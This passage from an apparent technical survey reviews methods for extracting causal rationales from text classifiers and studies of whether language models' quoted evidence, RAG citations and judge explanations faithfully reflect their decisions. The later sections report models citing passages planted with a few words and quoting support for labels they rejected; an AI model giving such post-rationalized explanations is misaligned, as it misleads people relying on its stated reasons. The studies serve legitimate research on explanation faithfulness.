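Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and ten remained after the statistical step. The last step confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The largest effects came from words shared between the two sentences, which made both models more likely to predict that the second follows from the first. Removing the overlap lowered the probability of that label by 11 to 15 points. Removing negation from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 8 points.

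The pattern most strongly associated with a label was a contrast such as "always" in the first sentence and "never" in the second. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, but the test did not show that either model relied on it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. The principle is sound, but this example supports it only weakly. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation did, and the test had only 27 pairs, probably too few to detect an effect of that size.

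The results on film sentiment give better support. Words like "superb" and "terrible" passed the statistical step, but removing them while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. None of the 13 patterns tested on two datasets counted as exploited. BERT may still use "superb", because the rewritten review has to stay positive and BERT can rely on its other words of praise. But the results show that rewriting a text doesn't necessarily lower a model's confidence by itself.

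### What the automated edits can miss

In one of the paper's examples, an edit passed the checks even though the sentence still contained a negation. The first sentence of a pair states that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The second denies this, using "neither" and "no one". GPT-4o rewrote the second sentence to state that the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". The code checks for "can't" but not "cannot", so it counted the negation as removed. If BERT responds to negation in general, edits like this one understate its reliance on negation.

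Negation can also be the evidence. In one of Kaushik and colleagues' pairs, the first sentence describes a man with glasses and the second states that he has no glasses. Deleting "no" makes the second sentence follow from the first instead of contradicting it. A model should therefore respond to "no" in this pair, and its response to negation is a fault only in pairs where negation doesn't determine the label.

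A person checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. The size of an effect is still uncertain, because GPT-4o often removed several patterns at once and an edit can't hold everything else in the text constant. A control edit that rewords the text but keeps the pattern would show how much of the fall comes from rewording.

The same difficulty is more serious in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. All ten patterns that reached the last step counted as exploited by both models when GPT-4o removed each one along with any other patterns in the text. Six contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities, which are plausible surface cues because mentioning a religion doesn't make a comment toxic. But the largest effect, a fall of 67 points for BERT, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults help make a comment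 toxic, just as "superb" helps make a review positive. UNMASK showed that the model depends on these insults, but its only basis for calling them spurious was GPT-4o's judgement when it proposed the pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava also retrained the models using the patterns, which gives an independent check on whether the patterns matter. Accuracy rose from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent for BERT and from 74.5 to 78.6 per cent for RoBERTa on HANS, a test set built to detect models that predict one sentence follows from another because the two share words. A simpler method achieved much of BERT's gain. With one of the retraining techniques, BERT reached 63.8 per cent using UNMASK's patterns and 60.5 per cent using ten single words chosen by their correlation with the label, though the second figure comes from one training run instead of three.

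On CivilComments, with comments grouped into 16 categories by identity and toxicity, retraining with UNMASK's patterns raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent for BERT and from 55.7 to 72.1 per cent for RoBERTa. An earlier study had reached 70.1 per cent using identity labels supplied by people. With a different retraining technique, however, the simple word list did better than UNMASK's patterns, by 69.3 to 66.0 per cent.

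UNMASK can find only cues that a line of code can detect, which rules out topic and style. Code can check whether a beer review contains the word "aroma", but not whether the reviewer liked the smell. To test whether an appearance classifier relies on praise for the aroma, a person or a closely supervised language model still has to rewrite that praise without changing the description of the beer's look.

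## Training an extractor to select causal text

The tests described so far evaluate an extractor after training. Some researchers have instead changed the training objective so that the extractor learns to prefer causal evidence to surface cues. MMI alone can't produce this preference, because text that is merely correlated with the label can predict it as well as text that causes it. Each new objective therefore adds an assumption about how the text and the label are related, and its rationales are causal only if that assumption holds.

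### Text that predicts the label the same way everywhere

INVRAT relies on dividing the data into environments. Chang and colleagues keep the MMI objective and add a condition:

maximise I(Y; Z) over M, subject to Z = M ⊙ X, M ∈ S and Y ⊥ E | Z

E is the environment a text comes from. Y ⊥ E | Z means that once the rationale Z is known, the environment adds no information about the label Y.

In the three-part text from their earlier example, X₁ (the cause), X₂ (an effect of the label) and X₃ (a bystander) each matched the label 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose there is a second environment that differs in one respect: X₁ equals 1 in 60 per cent of the texts instead of 50. The share of positive labels rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and Bayes' rule gives

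P(Y = 1 | X₂ = 1) = (0.9 × 0.58) / (0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.42) ≈ 0.926

The table shows how often each part matches the label.

| Part | First environment | Second environment, when the part is 1 | Second environment, when the part is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| X₂ | 0.9 | 0.926 | 0.867 |
| X₃ | 0.9 | 0.912 | 0.883 |

Only X₁ predicts the label in the same way in both environments, so only X₁ meets the condition.

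INVRAT enforces the condition with two predictors. Both receive the rationale, but only one is also told the environment. In the simplest version, the extractor minimises

loss without E + λ × (loss without E − loss with E)

If knowing the environment improves the predictions, the second term grows, and the extractor has a reason to select something else.

The signal can be very weak. If the two environments in the example are the same size, knowing the environment reduces the uncertainty that remains after seeing X₂ by only 0.0017 bits. The difference for the planted comma in the film reviews was almost 30 times as large. X₂ is also a slightly better predictor than X₁ in the combined data, by about the same amount, so INVRAT selects X₁ only if λ is about 1 or higher.

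The claim that INVRAT selects causal text assumes that the evidence has the same meaning in every environment while the strength of the cues varies. Chang and colleagues suggest using beer brands as environments, since some brands are better on appearance and others on palate. INVRAT does not penalise a cue whose strength is the same in every environment, like the comma planted in the beer reviews. It can also penalise real evidence. If drinkers like a barnyard smell in a gueuze but not in a lager, INVRAT penalises the sentence about smell because it predicts the score differently for the two styles.

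In their beer experiments, Chang and colleagues split strongly correlated reviews into two environments by how closely the other aspects' scores predicted the target score, rather than by brand. This calculation uses the target score, so the environment depends partly on the label, whereas in their causal graph the environment influences only the text. As a result, even the right sentence might not meet the invariance condition. INVRAT still found the description of a beer's appearance far more often than RNP did, so the split was useful, but the theory doesn't fully explain INVRAT's success.

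They also prove that, if their causal graph is correct, X₁ is the rationale with the lowest worst-case loss in new environments. This is a reason to want stable rationales even when only accuracy matters.

### Adjusting for a common cause

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Interventional Rationalization* that environments are hard to observe, and propose Inter-RAT, a method that does not need them. Their example is a crial case in which a defendant punches a man in a trivial quarrel. The man falls, hits his head and later dies, although the defendant tried to resuscitate him. The correct charge is manslaughter. A model readily predicts intentional homicide, because that charge is more common and often appears with the same words for violence and death. The extractor then overlooks the phrases that point to negligence.

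Yue and colleagues attribute this to a confounder, a common cause that influences both which words appear in the text and which words the extractor selects. Backdoor adjustment is a standard way to remove the influence of a confounder. Normally, the probability of selecting a rationale Z from a text X is

P(Z | X) = Σ P(Z | X, c) × P(c | X)

where the sum runs over the confounder's possible values c. The adjustment replaces the last factor with how common each value is overall:

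P(Z | do(X)) = Σ P(Z | X, c) × P(c)

Suppose that 90 per cent of cases with similar wording are intentional homicides, compared with 60 per cent of all cases, and the rest are manslaughter. Suppose also that the extractor selects the phrases about negligence 20 per cent of the time in the context of homicide and 80 per cent of the time in the context of manslaughter. Without adjustment, it selects them with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. With adjustment, the probability is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. (These numbers are invented.)

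Yue and colleagues find that limiting a rationale's length also creates a false correlation between the rationale and the label, so they make a similar adjustment there.

The adjustment works only if c covers the common causes that matter. Most of these are unobserved, so Yue and colleagues use the set of labels as a partial substitute. In a beer review, the labels are "positive" and "negative". If praise for taste and appearance go together because of the brewery's reputation, averaging over these two labels does not hold that reputation constant.

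### Unselecting one word at a time

CR, from Zhang and colleagues, needs neither environments nor a confounder. It tries to measure whether each selected word is both necessary and sufficient for the label y. For word j, they define the conditional probability of necessity and sufficiency as

CPNSⱼ = P(the label is y with word j selected, and is not y with word j unselected | X)

The other selections stay the same. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one review, but two assumptions give a lower bound. The first is that the observed label is the one the actual selection would produce. The second is that the text contains everything that influences both the selection and the label. Then

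CPNSⱼ ≥ max[0, P(y | word j selected) − P(y | word j unselected)]

where both probabilities also depend on the text and the other selections. Suppose the probability of a negative aroma label is 0.9 with "stale" selected and 0.6 without it. The bound is 0.3, and the true value lies between 0.3 and 0.4. It is exactly 0.3 under a third assumption, that unselecting a word never corrects a wrong label.

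CR estimates the two probabilities by running the predictor with and without the word. Testing every alternative to a selection of r words would take 2ʳ − 1 runs, so CR deselects a random sample of the selected words, one at a time. It then adds a reward to the training objective for words with high scores.

Zhang and colleagues define a rationale's score as the geometric mean of its words' scores, so one word scoring zero would make the whole score zero. During training, however, they add 1 to each word's score before taking the logarithm, so a useless word simply adds nothing to the reward. This makes the pressure to remove such words much weaker than the definition implies, contrary to their statement that the constant does not affect the optimisation.

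A more basic problem is that the probabilities come from the predictor. The definition refers to the label someone would have assigned after overlooking a word, but the estimate measures how the predictor's output changes. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", unselecting the full stop might reduce its confidence from 0.9 to 0.5. CR would then give the full stop a score of 0.4 and reward the extractor for keeping it. The estimate matches the definition only if the predictor has already learned what determines the label, which the causal term was supposed to help it learn.

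Repeated evidence causes the opposite error. If a reviewer calls a beer "gorgeous" and "beautiful", removing either word from the selection still leaves the other, so both may score low.

Zhang and colleagues support the measure with a simulation in which two variables determine the label and a third is a noisy copy of one of them. The two true causes had the highest average score. This is a favourable case, because the copy adds nothing once both causes are in the model. In their beer experiments, however, FR had the lowest estimated CPNS of the methods they compared, yet on aroma it selected the planted comma less than half as often as RNP. A low CPNS therefore did not mean that a method was more prone to select false cues. They suggest that FR selects cautiously and misses some necessary words.

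CR has better results on beer reviews without the comma. The table shows F1 without and with a fragmentation penalty, for rationales of about 10 per cent of the text.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 20.0 → 25.2 | 27.6 → 32.0 | 22.8 → 29.7 |
| VIB | 26.8 → 32.9 | 30.1 → 37.7 | 23.6 → 35.2 |
| INVRAT | 26.7 → 36.7 | 28.3 → 33.2 | 23.8 → 31.9 |
| CR | 28.0 → 39.0 | 39.0 → 49.1 | 26.5 → 38.1 |

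As in the planted-comma test, the gap between CR and VIB shows the effect of the causal term. The term added 9 to 11 points on aroma, much more than scores varied between training runs. On palate it added 2.9 points in both versions, about one standard deviation. On hotel location, CR scored 36.9 and VIB 35.3, with a standard deviation of 4.7 for VIB. The causal term seems to improve rationales on some tasks, but these beer reviews had weaker correlations between aspects, so the gain may not come from avoiding surface cues.

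Zhang and colleagues also applied CR to medical claims, to identify patients with geographic atrophy, an eye disease. Nobody had annotated these records, so the researchers checked whether the diagnoses selected as rationales, such as diabetes and an irregular heartbeat, were known risk factors. But a risk factor can predict a disease without causing it, so this check can't distinguish causal evidence from a surface cue.

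### Comparing the rationale with the full text

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang et al., 2023) replaces MMI with a criterion called minimum conditional dependence (MCD). MCD is based on d-separation, a rule for telling from a causal graph whether one variable still carries information about another once a third is known.

The rule examines every path between the two variables. If a path runs through a variable in a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), knowing B blocks it. If two arrows meet at B (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless B or one of its effects is known. In a beer review, taste and smell are linked by this path:

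taste comments ← brewery → smell comments → smell label

Knowing the smell comments blocks the path, so the taste comments give no further information about the smell label. The same reasoning applies to degeneration. Suppose an extractor selects a hyphen only from negative reviews. Both its choice and the label depend on the smell comments, so once those are known, the hyphen's presence in the rationale gives no further information about the label.

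MCD minimises the dependence between the label Y and the unselected text L, given the selected text Z. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the label doesn't influence any of the text, this dependence is zero exactly when Z contains every direct cause of the label in the text. Z can meet this condition and still include other text, so the sparsity penalty has to exclude it.

If L adds nothing, the rationale and the full text give the same probabilities for the label. MCD therefore measures the difference between them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. Training alternates between two steps:

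1. The predictor learns to classify both the full text and the rationale.
2. With the predictor frozen, the extractor minimises KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | Z)), along with the usual penalties for length and fragmentation.

This looks quite different from MMI, but with exact probabilities the two criteria are equivalent. The average divergence is

H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; Z)

The dataset fixes I(Y; X), so the rationale with the smallest divergence also has the most mutual information. MCD therefore favors causes no more than MMI does. If the evidence doesn't fit within the length limit, or a cue predicts better than any piece of evidence that does fit, MCD can select the cue, as MMI can.

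Any advantage must therefore come from the training procedure. MCD's predictor also learns from full texts, and the extractor has to match the predictor's full-text output, which makes a private code harder to maintain. DAR is similar, but its full-text predictor is a separate network. The experiments fit this explanation. When Liu and colleagues started training with the most reliable of the palate codes, which had cut RNP's F1 to 8.8 and FR's to 51.0, MCD still scored 63.1. With BERT on the cleaned appearance reviews, MCD scored 87.1 and RNP scored 14.7.

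The assumption that the label doesn't influence the text is also questionable. Liu and colleagues argue that it holds for most datasets because people collect texts before labelling them. But BeerAdvocate's reviewers both wrote the text and chose the scores, and Chang and colleagues treat the overall verdict as an effect of the smell score. In their three-part example, X₂ still carries information about the label once X₁ is known, so MCD can reduce the divergence to zero only by also selecting X₂.

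The proof also assumes that the text contains all the label's direct causes. On BeerAdvocate, a drinker's smell score depends on the beer, including anything about its smell that the review doesn't mention. Comments on palate could therefore help predict the smell score even when the comments on smell are already known.

### Scoring the text left over

In 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), which ignores the selected text and scores only what remains. The extractor maximises

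KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | L))

so it looks for the text whose removal changes the label's probabilities most. Removing a comment on taste from a review should make no difference to the appearance label if the comments on appearance are still there. Removing a remark about the glass makes no difference either. MRD therefore gives a surface cue the same score as plain noise, while MMI prefers the cue.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the correlation with the example of a brewery that is either reputable or not. The comments on taste and on appearance each match its reputation 90 per cent of the time, and the appearance label matches the appearance comments 90 per cent of the time. The taste comments therefore match the appearance label 75.6 per cent of the time. These numbers give the following scores, in bits, for the three criteria.

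| Selected text | MMI (higher is better) | MCD (lower is better) | MRD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on appearance | 0.53 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Comments on taste | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Plain noise | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

MMI, MCD and MRD all prefer the comments on appearance. The difference between them matters early in training, when the extractor may be selecting noise. Under MMI and MCD, switching from noise to the comments on taste improves the objective, and the extractor can get stuck there. Under MRD, only switching to the comments on appearance improves it. Liu and colleagues argue that methods like INVRAT and CR can achieve the same effect only with a carefully chosen penalty. If the penalty is too weak, the extractor still prefers cues to noise, and if it is too strong, the extractor may no longer prefer evidence to noise.

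MRD's signal weakens as cues get stronger. If the comments on taste matched the appearance label 88 per cent of the time instead of 75.6, removing the comments on appearance would lose only 0.06 bits of information instead of 0.33. Repeated evidence also weakens the signal. If two sentences praise the beer's look and the extractor can select only one, the remaining sentence may still be enough to predict the label.

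MRD also relies on the assumption that the label doesn't influence the text. In the three-part example, removing X₃ changes nothing, so MRD correctly rejects it. But removing either X₁ or X₂ loses 0.13 bits of information, so MRD scores the cause and the effect equally. A comma planted according to the label is also an effect of the label, so MRD would reward an extractor for selecting it.

MRD resembles 3PLAYER, except that 3PLAYER keeps the MMI objective alongside its penalty on the leftover text. Liu and colleagues tested MRD on the original beer reviews, not on the more strongly correlated reviews on which 3PLAYER failed.

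MRD also gives up RNP's guarantee that the prediction is based on the rationale, because its predictor trains on full texts and leftover texts but never on the rationale alone. Anyone who wants a classifier that uses only the selected text has to train another predictor on the extracted rationales. This loss is acceptable if the aim is to find what determines the label, but the highlights can't be presented as the reason for a particular model's decision.

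### Selecting what the network responds to

An extractor that avoids cues can still stop before it has found all the evidence. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to diminishing returns. A restaurant review might contain the sentence "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half alone shows that the review is positive, so an extractor that has found one half gains little from adding the other.

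The second piece, R₂, adds I(Y; R₂ | R₁) of information, which is often less than I(Y; R₂). For example, if two pieces of evidence each match the label 90 per cent of the time and make independent errors, the first provides 0.53 bits and the second adds only 0.21.

Liu and colleagues checked this with a trained RNP predictor on the aroma reviews. They replaced varying proportions of the words that people had marked as evidence with other words from the same review. As the share of genuine evidence increased, accuracy rose quickly at first, then more slowly above about 60 per cent. By contrast, the norm, or length, of the vector that the predictor's encoder produced from the text grew faster as that share increased.

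Their method, N2R ("norm to rationale"), uses this norm as the extractor's objective:

minimise −log ‖Enc(Z)‖

where Enc(Z) is the encoder's representation of the rationale. The predictor still learns to classify the rationale in the usual way. The idea comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained network's weights respond strongly to a limited range of patterns, mainly those it has learned, and produce vectors close to zero for other inputs. A large norm therefore suggests that the network can use the selected text.

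N2R's criterion isn't causal, because it doesn't change the text, compare environments or test whether the correct label would change. If the predictor has learned to rely on praise for a beer's taste, that praise should produce a large norm even when the label is about appearance. The predictor also learns from the extractor's selections, so N2R doesn't rule out the cycle that leads to degeneration. Liu and colleagues describe their goal as finding the parts of the input that the network can use, which is closer to faithfulness than to causality.

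N2R nevertheless agreed with human annotations better than RNP on all four text datasets tested. With about 15 per cent of the text selected, F1 rose from 66.5 to 72.7 for beer appearance, from 65.8 to 68.7 for aroma, from 46.8 to 48.6 for hotel service and from 35.6 to 39.8 for cleanliness. Adding the MMI objective back raised the scores further, to 75.2, 71.3, 49.5 and 40.4. This makes sense if MMI is more useful for finding the first part of the evidence and the norm is more useful for finding the rest.

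These gains are a reason to interpret the other methods' scores cautiously. A higher F1 can mean that an extractor avoids surface cues, but it can also mean that it covers more of a passage it had already found.

### What each method depends on

| Method | Extra information needed | Assumption behind the causal claim | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVRAT | A division of the data into environments | Evidence predicts the label in the same way everywhere, but cues do not | Keeps cues of constant strength; rejects evidence whose meaning varies |
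| Inter-RAT | Values for the confounder | The set of labels is an adequate substitute for the common causes | Leaves other common causes, such as a brewery's reputation, uncorrected |
| CR | None | The predictor reacts to a missing word as a person assigning the label would | Rewards a cue that the predictor relies on; undervalues repeated evidence |
| MCD | None | All direct causes of the label are in the text, and the label influences none of the text | Can choose a cue when space is short, as MMI can |
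| MRD | None | Same as MCD | Selects effects of the label; undervalues repeated evidence |
| N2R | None | Makes no causal claim | Selects whatever the predictor has learned to use |

### Scores on ordinary beer reviews

The table compares most of these methods on the original beer reviews, in which the aspects are still correlated. The scores are F1 for GRU networks that select about 10 per cent of the text. Liu and colleagues copied the first RNP score and the INVRAT and Inter-RAT scores from Yue and colleagues, and got the second RNP score by rerunning RNP in their 2024 experiments.

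| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP, copied score | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| RNP, new run | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
| INVRAT | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| Inter-RAT | 54.6 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| FR | 52.6 | 52.1 | 42.3 |
| MCD | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| MRD | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

MCD's advantage over RNP on appearance is 40 points using RNP's copied score, but only 4 points using the new run. On palate, its advantage over the new run is less than 1 point. RNP's copied scores also match those that Yuan and Yu list for the original reviews, so correlation may harm RNP much less than the copied scores suggest.

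The gap is larger on aroma, but RNP's new score there has a standard deviation of 21.7 over five runs, about what one failed run and four runs with an F1 near 54 would produce. Part of MCD's advantage on aroma may therefore come from avoiding occasional failed runs rather than from choosing the right aspect. FR's results also support this explanation, since it scores about as well as Inter-RAT despite having no means of removing correlations between aspects.

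MRD has the best results. Liu and colleagues compared it with other methods on three beer aspects and three hotel aspects, selecting three different shares of the text for each, and it had the highest F1 in 17 of the 18 settings. Its largest gain over MCD was 10.4 points, on the palate aspect of beer, but the two were almost equal in several other settings.

Inter-RAT did much worse when other researchers ran it. In the 2024 experiments on hotel reviews, its F1 was lower than RNP's in six of nine settings. In the N2R experiments, it scored lower than RNP on all four text datasets, including 51.4 against RNP's 66.5 on beer appearance and 32.8 against 46.8 on hotel service. In the A2I experiments, which used the less correlated beer reviews, Inter-RAT scored 41.6 on appearance and RNP scored 48.8, although the two selected somewhat different shares of the text.

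These results do not prove that backdoor adjustment makes rationales worse. All three sets of experiments come from Liu's group, which was promoting competing methods. In the N2R experiments, the group tuned RNP by hand but changed only the sparsity penalty in Inter-RAT's original settings. A fairer comparison would tune both methods equally. It would also test them on reviews with several known levels of correlation, because a method that removes surface cues should outperform RNP by a wider margin as the cues get stronger.

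## Passages that language models quote as evidence

A general language model can produce rationales without a trained extractor. If someone pastes in a beer review and asks for the appearance label and a supporting passage, the reply will look much like RNP's output.

RNP guarantees that the label depends only on the rationale, because its predictor receives nothing else. A language model has the whole review in its input when it produces the label, so the label need not depend on the quoted words. The model might base the label on praise for the beer's aroma, then quote "dark brown with a light tan head" because people usually quote that kind of description when asked about looks. The quotation would match the human annotations but have no effect on the label. Asking for the quotation before the label doesn't remove this possibility, because the model still has the rest of the review.

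In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model classified a sentence from a film review and, if its label was correct, had to pick out the words that supported the label. Agreement with human annotators on English sentences was mostly moderate, with a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6.

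Evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Brandl and Eberle found that the words the models picked mattered to their decisions, while salience methods tended to highlight formatting and structure. But Kamp and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fayyaz and colleagues in which salience methods were more faithful than the models' own explanations and closer to human rationales.

### Llama compared with trained extractors

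In the appendix of the A2I paper, Liu and colleagues compare their extractors with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They either prompted the model with one positive and one negative review, each with its rationale, or fine-tuned it on class labels without any rationales. The N2R paper by Liu and colleagues repeats the Llama scores for four of the six aspects, so the two appendices amount to one experiment. The table shows F1 against human annotations.

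| Aspect | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | RNP with A2I, about 10% selected | N2R, about 15% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.8 | 72.7 |
| Beer aroma | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| Beer palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.0 | – |
| Hotel location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 51.7 | – |
| Hotel service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.1 | 48.6 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 36.4 | 39.8 |

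Liu and colleagues conclude that their small extractors are comparable to Llama and sometimes better. The F1 scores support this, but the researchers did not limit how much text Llama could quote, reasoning that language models count badly. The share of the text that Llama quoted can be estimated by taking the share that people marked, multiplying it by recall and dividing by precision. By this estimate, the fine-tuned Llama quoted about 10 per cent of each appearance review. A2I is therefore a fairer comparison there than N2R, which selected about 50 per cent more text than Llama and had lower precision (81.9 per cent against 86.3).

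On hotel reviews, the fine-tuned model quoted only 5 or 6 per cent of the text, which limited its recall. Its precision on service was 77.3 per cent, compared with 46.8 per cent for RNP with A2I.

With two examples in the prompt, Llama did no better than chance on beer appearance, with a precision of 15.4 per cent compared with about 18.5 for random words. In one reply, it wrote a general comment and quoted phrases such as "nice bitter dry aftertaste" and "overall, a good beer". Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to extract the quoted phrases because the reply was in the wrong format, but the phrases did not describe the beer's appearance. Prompting worked much better on hotel location, where precision was 45.8 per cent compared with 8.5 for random words.

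The fine-tuned model also gave no label in about half of its replies on cleanliness and on one other hotel aspect, so Liu and colleagues did not report its accuracy. When a reply has no label, we can't ask whether the quotation explains the model's answer.

Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Quoting relevant passages from Wikipedia

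*LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tested quotation on a different task, judging whether a document is relevant to a search query. The study used two collections from INEX, a research initiative on searching structured documents. For 120 queries, human assessors had highlighted all the relevant text in Wikipedia articles, and nothing else. They found 4,858 relevant articles in the 2009 collection and 5,471 in the 2010 collection.

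The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini a query, an article and six worked examples, and asked for the relevant passages. The models mostly copied the text faithfully. About 70 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's replies on the 2009 collection contained fewer than ten characters that were not from the article. The table shows precision and recall, as percentages, for three sets of examples.

| Model | Length of example articles | 2009: precision | 2009: recall | 2010: precision | 2010: recall |
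|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Very short | 56.3 | 66.8 | 51.7 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Intermediate | 50.5 | 61.0 | 45.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Long | 52.3 | 70.6 | 46.9 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Very short | 61.9 | 71.6 | 61.2 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Intermediate | 61.1 | 66.6 | 61.4 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Long | 57.8 | 80.9 | 52.8 | 83.6 |

Recall is higher than precision in every row, partly because the models quoted too much. With the long examples, Llama quoted more than half of the article in 81 per cent of cases in the 2009 collection. GPT-4.1-mini quoted more than the human assessors had highlighted in 72 per cent of cases in the 2010 collection. Quoting an entire article guarantees perfect recall, and it also gives high precision if most of the article is relevant. Long articles with short relevant passages are therefore a better test, and precision tended to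 be lower on them.

Saha and colleagues also collected the hard cases, in which neither model had exceeded 20 per cent precision with any set of examples. On these, a third model, GPT-4o-mini, averaged 15 to 25 per cent, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for the other two. The researchers attribute this to stronger reasoning, but the comparison favours GPT-4o-mini because they selected cases on which the other two models had done badly.

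The choice of examples in the prompt made a large difference on the hard cases. GPT-4o-mini's precision in the 2009 collection was 34.2 per cent when the examples came from queries whose relevant passages made up a small share of each article, and 16.2 per cent when those passages made up a large share. The examples probably teach the model how much to quote, so a low score against annotations may reflect the prompt as much as the model's ability to recognise evidence.

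A model can evidently quote a passage in support of a label that it would not itself have given. In a separate prompt, Saha and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini whether each article was relevant, and it labelled 39 per cent of the relevant articles in the 2009 collection, or about 1,900, as irrelevant. But when they asked it for relevant passages, using the very short examples, it declined for only 19 articles. It must therefore have quoted evidence of relevance from more than 1,800 articles that it had labelled irrelevant. The quoting prompt probably encouraged this by implying that the article contained relevant information.

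### Moving a citation with four words

Changing the input can show what determines a model's choice of evidence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, using a language model that answers questions from retrieved passages and cites them. They copied statements from the model's answers into other passages to see whether the model would then cite those passages. They use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model selects an answer before finding a passage to support it.

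Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

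Across four datasets, the citation moved to the altered passage for 2.9 to 14.8 per cent of claims. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could instead be a literal way of following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage does contain the words.

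A control without the added words is important for any test of this kind. One version of the experiment added words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90 per cent of the time with the added words and every time without them, so the high rate is not evidence that the added words led the model to cite the passage.

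### Changing the labels on a judge's texts

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, applied a similar intervention to language models that act as judges. Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of a document, chose the better one or declared a tie, and explained their decision. The texts stayed fixed while the researchers changed the information about their source:

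- **Blind:** no source labels.
- **True:** the label "LLM" on summary 1 and "TradML", for a traditional extraction system, on summary 2.
- **Inverted:** the same labels swapped.
- **Placebo:** official-looking badges with no information about quality.

In most of the tests, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so even the "true" labels were partly made up. The summaries were about equally good. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one judged 94 of them ties and the other 92.

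With an ordinary prompt and no labels, the judges chose summary 1 between 46 and 55 per cent of the time. This rose to between 75 and 100 per cent with the true labels, and stayed in that range when the labels were inverted. The paper presents the rise as evidence that judges follow labels, but if they had simply preferred the text marked "LLM", inverting the labels would have shifted their choices to summary 2. The labels clearly affected the rankings, but not as their meaning would predict. When both summaries were identical, the judges declared a tie about 98 per cent of the time despite the labels.

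The explanations changed even when the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues reported an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, between explanations with and without labels. This is hard to believe, because by their formula the numerical representations of the two explanations would point in largely opposite directions, which would be odd for two comments on the same summaries. It is also unclear how much a harmless edit to the prompt would change the wording.

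The researchers tested two remedies. Asking judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding did not make them robust. They declared a tie in 71 to 84 per cent of cases without labels, but only 8 to 22 per cent with the true labels. The other remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, quoting the text, without giving a verdict.
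2. It scores the summaries using only these notes, which it may not change.
3. It adds up the scores to reach a verdict.

With this method, ties stayed between 82 and 94 per cent whether the labels were absent, true or inverted. This is clearly more stable, but a judge that always declared a tie would also be perfectly stable. Checking that the method can still identify a better summary requires pairs with a known winner.

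In Proof-Before-Preference, as in RNP, the decision is supposed to depend only on selected evidence. RNP enforces this with a mask, while Proof-Before-Preference relies on an instruction, and its prompt still contains the full texts and their labels. Passing only the quotations to a separate model would enforce the restriction, although the choice of quotations could still encode information that the quotations don't state.

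The study tests free-text explanations rather than extraction, and it reports no confidence intervals. Its design is still useful for testing quotations because it keeps the evidence fixed, changes something that shouldn't matter, and includes a placebo.

### Combining annotations with a cue intervention

Measuring overlap with human annotations shows whether a quotation is plausible, and changing a cue shows whether something other than the quoted passage affects the label. The two tests are most informative when run on the same texts. All numbers in the following example are invented.

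Suppose a model labels 200 beer reviews for appearance, half of them positive, and quotes a passage to support each label. Annotators have already marked the descriptions of the beer's look. The cue is a line about the brewery above the review, which should not affect a label based on those descriptions. Each review comes in three versions:

- **No line:** the review alone.
- **Neutral line:** "registered brewery" above every review.
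- **Misleading line:** "award-winning brewery" above negative reviews and "brewery with many complaints" above positive ones.

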